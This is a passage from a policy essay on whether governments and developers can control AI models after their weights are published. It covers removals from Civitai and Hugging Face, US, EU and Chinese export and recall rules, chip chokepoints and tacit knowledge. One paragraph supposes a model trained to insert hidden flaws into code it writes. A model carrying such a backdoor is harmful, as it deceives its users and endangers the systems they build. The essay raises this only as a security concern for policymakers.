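Civitai provides some evidence for this. 404 Media found about a tenth as many models on Hugging Face as Civitai had deleted, and people could not find them there by searching for a celebrity's name. The news site had predicted in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that the ban would seriously hamper the making of such images, at least for a time. Another site, Tensor.Art, restricted similar models soon afterwards, and makers began to run out of convenient places to put them, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest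 Platforms*. However, that tenth counts only the copies a reporter found on one platform, and the archivists were still adding more. The most popular models were probably also the most likely to survive, so use may have fallen by much less than 90%.

Download counts need similar care. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page showed 3.77 million downloads for the community copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in April 2025, and by November the figure on Hugging Face was 2.36 million. Since the count fell, it must cover a recent period rather than all downloads to date. The 37% fall is weak evidence of a delayed effect from Runway's removal, because downloads of a companion model from the same account, used for editing parts of an image, fell by 86%. Both models had lost their official pages long before, so something else must explain most of the difference between the two falls. Newer image models had also appeared,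 which would reduce the use of an old one even without a removal.

Researchers could better measure the effect of a removal by adding up the downloads of every known copy before and after it, then comparing the change with that of a similar model that stayed online. They could also ask people with ordinary computer skills to find and run a copy, and record how many succeed within an hour. If 80 out of 100 succeeded before the removal and 30 afterwards, the removal would have stopped half the group from running a copy within an hour. Repeating the test after a month and again after a year would show whether the effect lasts. Neither method would detect private copies, so investigators should also track the harm, for instance by measuring the share of newly discovered abuse images that came from the model.

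Removal also has a legal effect. Once a developer has publicly withdrawn a model and explained why, a company that still offers it cannot easily claim ignorance, and other platforms have clear grounds for refusing it. *Legal issue(s)*, by osanseviero, records that when Meta complained about a LLaMA page on Hugging Face, a staff member posted the complaint publicly and invited both sides to respond. This notified everyone who visited the page that Meta had not authorised the copy.

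Removing a model also inconveniences ordinary users. In aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user who wanted to train a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 asked for help because the official page had vanished, and another user promptly pointed to an identical copy. The removal delayed this person only slightly, but it left them relying on a stranger's file instead of the developer's. That file could have been altered, and the user would have needed to check its hash against a trusted record of the original to rule this out. Software that downloaded the model automatically from the official address would have stopped working until somebody updated it.

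### Fixes that never reach the copies

A developer may prefer to repair a published model, but must then get people to install the new version. Some holders never hear about it. Others, such as a hospital, may have spent months testing the old version and would need to repeat that work. A clear warning and an easy upgrade can help in these cases because the holder would benefit from the fix, but they don't help when the fix is meant to restrict what the holder can do with the model.

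Stability AI, which had supported the development of Stable Diffusion, released a safer version 2.0 in 2022 after removing sexual images from the training data. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, said that an open model could not safely be trained on both children and sexual content. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reported that part of the community objected. The safer version was free and easy to obtain, but no one had to give up the old one, and Thorn found that two years later offenders still preferred models built on version 1.5.

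Fixes also depend on several people besides the developer. If a developer corrects its original model, anyone who fine-tuned the old version has to fine-tune the new one, someone else has to compress the result again, and the user has to download it. The developer may not know that most of these people exist. If each of the three steps happens with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the fix reaches only 0.8³, or about 51%, of the users at the end of the chain.

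Hosting companies can move their own customers to a newer model without the customers having to do anything. DeepInfra, which runs models for others, stopped offering Stable Diffusion 1.5 because few people used it. According to its *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page, it now sends requests for the old model to a newer one. A host could do the same for safety reasons, and a developer can make the corrected version the one that new users find first. Both measures improve what people get by default, but neither changes a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that someone runs at home.

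## What one country can do about a model that is already public

No government can make every holder of a published model delete it, but each has power over the people and companies within its jurisdiction. It can require domestic developers to get permission before they publish, order a developer or platform to stop distributing a model, or limit who may use it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, meaning scarce inputs or services that many users must rely on. A weight file stops being a chokepoint once its developer publishes it. China's new rules apply mainly before publication, the European Union's apply mainly to distribution, and recent American proposals concern use.

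### American export law and the exception for published technology

The US Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive technology through the Export Administration Regulations. These do not cover technology or software that is "published", meaning that its owner has made it public without restricting further distribution. Posting a file on a public website counts as publishing it. The exception protects scientific papers and open-source software, and it is also practical because controlling exports of a file achieves little when people abroad can already download it.

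A developer can remove its weights from US export regulations by publishing them, although it might need a licence to send them privately to one foreign customer. The Commerce Department could change this. Since 2020, it has controlled certain computer files for making gun parts even after someone posts them online. A similar exception for weights would apply to American developers before they release a model. The department could also punish anyone within its reach who reposted an old model, but it would have no way to retrieve the copies people already have.

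The department first tried to control weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted unpublished models weaker than the best published one, so each stronger open release could have exempted more of them. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

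In June 2026, the same administration used export law to make Anthropic suspend two hosted models, which the company could switch off. The regulations still did not cover published weights. The federal review of new models also excludes open-weight models. This spares universities and small developers a delay, but after a model's weights are published, a review's findings can no longer affect every copy.

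### Whether weights are speech

Requiring Americans to get a licence before publishing weights might violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, where an official decides in advance whether someone may publish. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

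The nearest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a US requirement that he get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. In 1999, a panel of federal appeal judges ruled that source code could be protected expression and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before any final ruling. In 2001, another appeal court upheld an order against a website that had posted DeCSS, a program for unlocking DVDs, though copies remained easy to find elsewhere. The court accepted that code was speech but reasoned that the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

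Weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than Bernstein's program. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas a training process calculates weights, and nobody can read them in the ordinary sense. But researchers learn from weights by examining and altering them, and they publish the results for one another. A court could also treat the developer's choices about how a model should answer as expression. A court that followed the DeCSS case would probably require the government to show that a restriction served an important purpose and did not burden much more speech than necessary. A licence requirement limited to models with a demonstrated dangerous ability would be easier to defend than one for every large model.

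Vagle proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts to settle the question. These could resemble the protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court's 1965 decision on film censorship, which required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove there that the law did not protect it. Similar rules for weights would prevent officials from blocking a release by never answering. They would also limit the time for testing, which could be a serious drawback when a dangerous ability takes months to find.

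### China's draft export catalogue

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The previous revision, in July 2025, added several technologies for making lithium-ion batteries, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), an English translation. On 16 October 2026, the government proposed adding 40 more technologies, 23 of them related to AI. Announcement No. 48 of the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) opened the draft to public comment until 15 November. The announcement excluded any technology that was already public through open-source release or academic papers.

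According to Rong (荣, 2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine *Nanfengchuang*, the draft would restrict any large model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least 2 trillion weights, or has an ability that ranks among the world's top ten. It would also restrict a model of any size that a company trained on what Chinese law calls "important data". If the company used "core data", the most sensitive category, the draft would prohibit the export altogether.

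The limit on calculations is much harder to reach than the limit on weights. A common estimate of the calculations in pretraining is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion weights for each token, so its training would reach 10²⁶ calculations only after about 160 trillion tokens. Its total of 2.8 trillion weights exceeds the other limit regardless of how many tokens it was trained on. Qwen 3.8 27B, the model that people can most easily run at home, is very far below both limits. It would need more than 600 trillion tokens to reach the first, and it has about one seventy-fourth of the weights needed to reach the second.

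The ranking condition is less predictable, because whether a model is in the top ten depends on what others publish. Rong gives the example of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights but ranks in the top ten. DeepSeek had already published it under the permissive MIT licence, so the draft would hardly affect it. The draft would also hardly affect the open versions of Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than 2 trillion weights, but it is closed, so it does not qualify for the exclusion.

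How a restricted model is treated depends on what the company does with it. The table follows the ministry spokesperson's explanation, as reported by Xie and Huang (谢 and 黄, 2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*.

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access from abroad through an API, website or app | Outside the controls on model technology |
| Lets users run a lightweight version on their own devices | Outside the controls on model technology |
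| Publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence |
| Installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
| Installs the model locally for a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |

Under an automatic licence, the company reports the export and can go ahead almost at once. The draft therefore favours open release over a private transfer to one foreign buyer, even though publication makes the technology available to all foreigners. The ministry also wants to encourage open-source development, and a private sale may involve training data, technical help and rights that a public download does not.

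A temporary registration duty took effect with the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. Companies must register before they export any technology in the draft, including exports already under way. The duty applies if they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use abroad, or come under a foreign owner or controller, and the ministry can add other situations. Companies must name the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. These requirements suit a sale much better than a free release to unknown people.

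Early accounts differed over how strict this was. Some headlines called the draft an "AI ban", while *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, described the registration as an approval. Announcement No. 48 calls for registration and sets no separate approval step. By 22 October, six days after the duty began, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, published models and licensed them for use abroad, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to the state broadcaster. No final catalogue had appeared in news reports by early December, so registration still applied.

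The Chinese government could make the existing system much stricter by no longer granting automatic licences for open releases. The next model could then stay inside China while officials considered it. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion piece in The Straits Times, Catherine Thorbecke interprets the draft as a signal that Beijing can stop the outflow of models, though it is not doing so now. Foreign start-ups and research institutions that rely on Chinese models would lose future versions but keep the ones they have.

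Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded in August that Beijing could stop such releases but had chosen not to. Publication brings Chinese developers users, investment and talent, and helps them compete when a chip shortage makes it hard to serve many customers themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change this policy, because anyone who used a model to organise opposition would still have to reach people through closely monitored platforms. He thinks a growing threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests is a more plausible reason for a clampdown. The October draft fits that view fairly well, because it would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict technology for finding software flaws.

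Rong connects the new rules with Manus, an AI agent whose Chinese developer moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. In April 2026, Chinese regulators ordered the parties to cancel the deal, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. China could reverse the sale because one party's ownership of a company prevents another's, and because the parties had assets and staff to lose. If Manus had instead published a model's weights, no order to the two companies could have restored China's control of the model.

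### The European power to request a recall

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's distribution, withdraw it or recall it, where necessary and appropriate. The Commission can also request that the provider meet its ordinary duties, or reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation. Its AI Office may discuss the problem with the provider first, and the Commission can make any promises the provider gives in that discussion binding. A provider that ignores a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

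The Act regulates open-source models more lightly, but Article 93 still applies to them. Their providers need not prepare certain technical documents, and providers outside the Union need not appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemptions do not apply to a model that poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. By the estimate above, Kimi K3 would pass that level after training on about 16 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a model of its size. K3 might not count as open-source anyway, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that, like Moonshot's, require large users to sign a separate commercial agreement.

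The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, so by early December it had held that power for only four months. Providers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, but not to K3.

Suppose the Commission asked Moonshot to recall K3. Moonshot could delete its official files and stop selling access to Europeans. It could also ask the larger businesses that have signed separate agreements with it to delete their copies. These businesses are easy to find and some might lose their licence if they refused, so this part of the recall could work well. Moonshot could do little more than publish a warning for everybody else.

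That might still be enough to comply, since the Act defines a recall by what it aims to achieve. But the definition covers AI systems, while Article 93 applies the word to models, so it is uncertain how successful the Commission could require a recall to be.

Article 93 is directed at the provider, so it mostly does not cover other people who share or modify K3. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing K3's safeguards or compressing its weights would take a tiny fraction of that. To get modified versions removed, European authorities would have to act through hosting platforms, for example under the Digital Services Act, the Union's law on online services. They would first have to establish that the file itself was illegal,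 and a platform might then hide it only from visitors in Europe.

Moonshot could also refuse. The Commission could fine it, but if the company had no property in Europe, collecting the money would depend on help from China. The threat of a fine would matter more to a developer with large European revenue. Because the weights are public, the Commission's staff can at least download the model and test it without the developer's cooperation.

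How much such a recall helps depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose 20% of all copies are in the Union and 90% of their holders obey. About 82% of copies worldwide would remain (1 − 0.2 × 0.9), so a criminal could easily find one and use it against Europeans from abroad. But if the danger is that K3 gives hospitals wrong advice about drug doses, and hospitals obey at the same rate, the recall would protect 90% of the European hospitals that used it.

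### Blocking a service or an import

Italy showed in 2025 how quickly a government can act against a hosted service. On 28 January, its data protection authority, the Garante, asked the companies behind DeepSeek's app what personal data they collected and where they kept it. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data.

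DeepSeek had published the weights of R1, the model behind its app, ten days before the Garante's order, and the order did not cover them. An Italian company could still download R1 and run it on a server in Milan, and many foreign hosts offered it too. The order was meant to protect personal data. A copy on the company's own server sends no conversations to DeepSeek, so the main reason for blocking the app did not apply to it.

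Blocking a service can also persuade its owner to make changes. South Korea's privacy regulator had DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its app in February 2025, and the app returned in April after the company revised its privacy terms. DeepSeek had users in South Korea to regain, but a developer that has published weights and sells nothing in a country has much less reason to negotiate with that country's regulator.

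The United States has stopped imports of foreign software before. In June 2024, the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus program to Americans, and from updating existing copies after September. The ban did not penalise people who kept using the program, but it gave them a reason to stop, because an antivirus program soon becomes much less useful without updates. A language model without updates also becomes outdated, but it can still write code or translate a letter as well as it did on the day it was downloaded.

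A ban on downloading Chinese weights would face further legal obstacles. The emergency law that presidents often use to restrict foreign trade has an exception for "informational materials", such as books and films. Federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020, but no court has decided whether it covers weights. Americans also have some right under the First Amendment to receive publications from abroad. The Supreme Court upheld a later law against TikTok in January 2025, but largely because the app could send Americans' data to China. As in the Italian case, that reasoning barely applies to a model that runs entirely on American machines.

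In July 2026, companies with very different interests opposed the idea of a broad American ban, including the signatories of the industry letter and Anthropic, which competes with Chinese open-weight models. In November, two committee chairs in Congress recommended something narrower.

### Limits on who may use a model

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs found that start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping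 the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative. The report is not legally binding.

Limits on government purchasing are among the easier measures to enforce, because a contractor that wants public money must accept the government's terms. They do not stop anyone from publishing or downloading a model, so they raise fewer free-speech problems. The United States already keeps Kaspersky software off federal systems and restricts contractors' use of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei.

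Deciding which models count as Chinese is difficult. A contractor may buy a coding tool from an American company that fine-tuned a Chinese model and renamed it. Investigators could trace the model's origin from its weights, but the company may keep them secret. A purchasing rule would therefore need to make suppliers disclose which model they started from and penalize them for lying. It would also have to specify whether a model counts as Chinese if an American developer trained it on a Chinese model's outputs.

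The security case is stronger for some uses than others. A Chinese developer could in principle train a model to insert a hidden flaw when it writes certain code, and existing tests cannot rule this out. That is a good reason for caution when using the model to write a power station's control software, but a weaker reason to keep it from a contractor that summarises public documents with it. American models can also contain hidden faults.

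A state can also make possession of a model a crime. In February 2025, the British government introduced a bill that covered AI tools designed to make images of child sexual abuse, with up to five years in prison for possessing one. Police can enforce such a law when they search a suspect's computer, even if they cannot find every copy. The law burdens few honest people because these tools have almost no lawful use. A ban on possessing a general model such as Qwen 3.8 27B would be much harder to justify, because a schoolteacher may run the same model as a criminal.

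### Comparing the tools

| Tool | What it reaches | Speed | Cost to lawful users | How people can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before publication | Every future copy of a domestic developer's new model | Effective at once, but delays each release | Everyone waits for a model or goes without it | Leak the weights or develop the model abroad |
| Recall request to the developer | Official files and known customers | Probably weeks or months | Loss of an official source and of support | Use a copy from someone else |
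| Order to hosting platforms | Public pages within the state's reach | Days, once officials have a legal ground | Honest users have to find another source | Use foreign sites or BitTorrent |
| Block on a hosted service | Customers of that service in one country | Two days in the Italian case | Loss of the app, but other hosts remain | Use another host or run the weights |
| Purchasing limit | Public bodies and their contractors | Months or years, as contracts change | Replacing and retesting software | Hide which model a product uses |
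| Ban on possession | Everyone in the country, if police can find a copy | Deters at once, but cases take months | Small for a narrow ban, large for a general one | Keep the copy private |

Requiring a licence before publication has by far the widest reach, because it can prevent copies from existing. But it does nothing about a model that is already public or one that a foreign developer publishes. Every other tool in the table affects only some people in one country and depends heavily on their willingness to obey.

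Lawful users are more likely to obey than criminals, which creates the main problem with a general ban. Let B be what lawful users lose by switching to the best permitted model, F the harm they avoid from faults in the banned one, and H the harm that malicious users do with it beyond what they could do with another model. If a share a of lawful use and a share m of malicious use stops, the ban does more good than harm when:

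a × F + m × H > a × B

If a ban stops 95% of lawful use but only 10% of malicious use, and the model has no faults that endanger its lawful users, the ban is worthwhile only if the harm from malicious use (H) is more than 9.5 times the benefit of lawful use (B). If the ban stopped half of the malicious use, perhaps because most of it came from casual users, H would need to be more than 1.9 times B. If the harm that the model's faults cause lawful users (F) is greater than B, the ban is justified even if it stops no malicious use.

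Supporters of restrictions on Chinese models mostly rely on F. They worry about hidden flaws and dependence on a foreign supplier, and both dangers fall on the businesses that would obey the restrictions. The House chairs' warning that removal could take years also supports acting early, before companies build more of their work around the models. But the danger of dependence is limited, because China can stop future releases, as its draft catalogue shows, but cannot switch off a copy in an American data centre.

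Opponents emphasise B, which includes more than the price of a subscription. GLM 5.2, which Hugging Face's staff fell back on after the July 2026 break-in, comes from the Chinese developer Z.ai. A general ban would have taken that tool from the defenders while leaving any attacker abroad free to download it. A ban also reduces the competition that keeps hosted models' prices down, and it may encourage other countries to exclude American models in return.

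B would be much smaller if an American open-weight model were nearly as good and nearly as cheap. The chairs' two recommendations therefore work best if the government helps developers publish such models before it restricts Chinese ones. Many companies might then switch without a government order, and a restriction on sensitive infrastructure would be only a small burden on the remaining users. If the restriction came first, contractors would have to buy hosted access or use something worse.

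## Finding out who has leverage

Every tool a government has against a published model works through somebody else, such as a developer, a platform or a contractor. To find out which of them matter most, an official can take one activity at a time, such as training a model or serving it to customers, and ask what it requires, who supplies that, and where the user would turn if the supplier refused. A supplier has leverage if its refusal would stop the activity or make it much harder. Size is only a hint of leverage, because a company with half the market has little over customers who can switch to a competitor in an afternoon.

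### When one refusal is enough

A developer needs chips, electricity, data and a skilled team to train a leading model, and cannot train it if any of these is missing. Someone who wants to use a published model needs only one working source out of many. Suppose that each of five bodies refuses to cooperate with probability 0.2, independently of the others. If an activity needs all five, the probability that it stops is:

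1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

If any one of the five is enough, the probability is:

0.2⁵ = 0.0003

The five bodies are equally willing to refuse in both cases, but they are about two thousand times more likely to stop an activity that needs all of them than an activity that needs only one. Real refusals are not fully independent, since five hosting companies in one country may all obey the same order. An official should therefore count the states involved as well as the companies.

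The table applies these questions to the main things people do with a model. Nobody keeps a list of the organizations that can do each one, so the numbers are rough orders of magnitude.

| Activity | Scarce input | How many can do it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a leading model | Tens of thousands of advanced chips and an experienced team | One or two dozen companies, nearly all American or Chinese | Chip suppliers, the data centre's owner or the home state |
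| Publishing it | The unpublished weights | The developer, or a thief | The developer, or its home state before the release |
| Hosting downloads | Visitors, since storage is cheap | A handful of large platforms, but also any BitTorrent user | The platform or its state, but nobody in the case of BitTorrent |
| Serving it from a cloud | Servers with spare accelerators | Dozens of companies for a very large model, hundreds for a small one | The host, the owner of its machines or a state where either does business |
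| Running it on one's own servers | Money for the machines and engineers to run them | Thousands of organisations for a very large model | The organisation, or a state that can inspect the site |
| Running it on a laptop | A good laptop and a small enough model | Millions of people | The owner, or police who seize the laptop |

Until a model's weights are published, every user depends on the developer, which depends on a few suppliers. Afterwards, users no longer need the developer's consent, and control passes to anyone who owns a machine that can run the model. For a model as large as Kimi K3, those owners are still mostly companies and public bodies, which a state can find. Control over a small model spreads much faster, because millions of people own a machine that can run it on the day of release.

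### Who makes, owns and rents the chips

Chip supply is the most concentrated point in the table. Gomes (2026) observes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the leading chips come essentially from one designer, Nvidia, and one manufacturer, TSMC. Huawei is the main Chinese alternative. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 6 million, and its flagship chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. Huawei will therefore produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia this year.

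Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep an AI chip from sitting idle. Epoch AI, the research group that published Somala and Bye's estimates, expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. By then, however, weak chips will limit Huawei more than the memory shortage will.

A few American companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Chinese companies held just over 5%. Gomes cites 2025 data that give China a larger share, about 15%, and the United States three-quarters. Those data count large clusters by country, whereas Epoch AI counts chips by the company that owns them. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign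 by necessity?* that the United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced systems.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which could in principle refuse to renew a contract. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million, although the first two estimates are too uncertain to show which company was ahead. The five leading American developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, so a developer that lost one supplier might find another, though not quickly.

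The market for rented computing is concentrated too. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), using data from Synergy Research Group, reports that Amazon had 26% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, and Oracle and Alibaba 4% each. These shares cover every kind of cloud computing, so they show only roughly who could refuse to run an AI model. If the three largest companies all refused to run a published model, its users could still turn to the providers with the other 39% of the market, and a small model would need very little of their computing capacity.

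### One Chinese data centre and one American

National totals do not show how much computing power a developer can put into a single model. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They counted the cooling units in satellite images, calculated how much heat these could remove, and from that worked out how much electricity the computers could use. Then they used Huawei's past sales to estimate which chips were inside.

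Horinger's estimated capacity is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

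The difference matters less for training one model than the ratio suggests. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision common in training. If a developer achieves 40% of that, the number of seconds needed for a training run of 10²⁶ calculations on n chips is:

10²⁶ ÷ (n × 10¹⁵ × 0.4)

That is about 36 days at Horinger and two and a half days at Colossus 2. The estimate for Horinger is optimistic because it assumes that the whole site works on one model and that Huawei's chips work together as efficiently as Nvidia's. Still, a single Chinese site could probably train a model of this size in a few months at worst.

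A developer also needs computing power for experiments before the final training run and for serving customers afterwards. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research computing power for work other than final training runs. A chip shortage is therefore likely to leave Chinese developers with fewer experiments and fewer customers, but it doesn't prevent them from training a strong model and publishing it. If Webster is right that they publish because they lack the chips to serve many customers themselves, tighter controls could give them more reason to publish.

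### The American rule on remote access

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips may still rent them in another country. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security moved to limit this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions on shipping chips.

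According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. The companies are those that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also applies when an owner of chips later transfers them or starts using them to serve such customers.

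The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's calculations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. By the formula above, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations would take about ten years on that many chips. But Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32, so a data centre could run more than 20 copies for Chinese customers without reaching the limit. The rule therefore still lets Chinese customers run models, but makes it much harder for them to rent enough chips to train a leading one.

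Data centres that share work through a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a large site into small ones. A Chinese company could still rent from many unconnected operators, each below the limit, but training one large model would be very slow on chips that cannot exchange data quickly. The company could also hide who owns it, since the licence requirement depends on what the seller knows.

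The Bureau has leverage over foreign data centres because they will want more chips. Those that already provide significant computing power to the companies covered have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Someone who holds published weights can keep running them without needing anything further from anyone. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which the Bureau considers likely routes for diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the seller reports the transaction.

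The November rule also formally repealed most of the Biden administration's framework, including its export classification for model weights. The American government now controls the machines that train models much more tightly than the weights. Khawam's argument about chokepoints supports this choice. The rule's details may still change, since the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the Bureau's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable.

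### Downloads, data and feedback

Hugging Face is unusual among hosting platforms because most people look there first. It held more than two million public models by 2025. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of its downloads over the year to August 2026, the largest share of any country. This figure shows where the models came from, not who used them. The chief executive, Clément Delangue, thinks Chinese developers have gained from building openly on one another's work while the large American ones work "in silos". His company depends on open models, so he has a reason to favour this explanation.

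Hugging Face is based in New York, so an American order to hide Chinese models would immediately affect a large part of its traffic. But most users of these models could do without the site. Chinese developers also publish on ModelScope, a similar platform that Alibaba runs, and people could move there within days. As with earlier removals, the order would mostly deter casual users, while a company whose product depends on one of the models would get it elsewhere.

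Data gives a developer leverage mainly when others cannot collect it. Nearly everyone can collect public web text, but a hosted provider also sees which requests fail, which answers its users reject and what they ask for next, and it can use this to train its next model. OpenAI serves about a billion people, according to Epoch AI, so it receives a very large amount of this feedback.

The developer of an open-weight model sees only the requests that pass through its own service. Tan and colleagues warn that feedback from other uses can remain scattered across the many places where people run the model. If a thousand hospitals each correct a model's mistakes on their own machines, nobody has the full set of corrections. Hospitals may want a local copy because it keeps their data private, but that privacy also prevents the developer from learning what went wrong. Publishing a model can therefore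 let more people use it while providers of hosted models keep an advantage in improving theirs.

### What weights carry and what people still have to know

People know things about training models that no file contains. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) examines this kind of unwritten knowledge among American weapons designers. The designers had detailed computer simulations, but they needed judgement to decide when to trust them. They developed that judgement over years of designing and testing weapons alongside experienced colleagues.

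MacKenzie and Spinardi also examined how long other countries took to repeat the wartime American project, which produced a bomb in about three years. The Soviet Union had spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and obtained a detailed description of it, but did not test its own until 1949. Britain had sent scientists to work at Los Alamos and did not test until 1952. Shortages of uranium and plutonium explain some of this time, but the designs clearly didn't remove the need for skilled work. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons and the designers retired, some of the skill would disappear, and the weapons would be partly "uninvented".

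The comparison with bomb designs fits training a model much better than using one. Unlike a bomb design, which others still have to carry out, a weight file is a finished product. The developer's judgement about data, settings and failed experiments has already shaped the weights, so users benefit from it without understanding it. Some of the know-how for running the file is also built into free software such as vLLM.

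The weights don't contain instructions for training a successor, or a record of which data mixtures the developer rejected and how its engineers noticed and rescued a run that was going wrong. Tan and colleagues add that developers often don't release the later training and tools that make a model useful. The teams that do this work are large. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 listed more than 500 contributors, and DeepSeek's report on its V3 model the same year listed about 200. A state that attracts such people, or an employer that keeps them, has some leverage over future models but hardly any over copies of an existing one.

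Unwritten knowledge can also limit what a criminal gains from a model. Instructions for growing a pathogen do not give the reader a laboratory worker's practical skill. This offers some reassurance, but it is a poor basis for a permanent policy, because a model that can watch someone work and correct each mistake could teach part of what apprentices once had to learn from colleagues. Nuclear weapons could be "uninvented" only if people stopped practising making them, whereas the number of people who practise with AI models is growing.

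### How falling costs widen access

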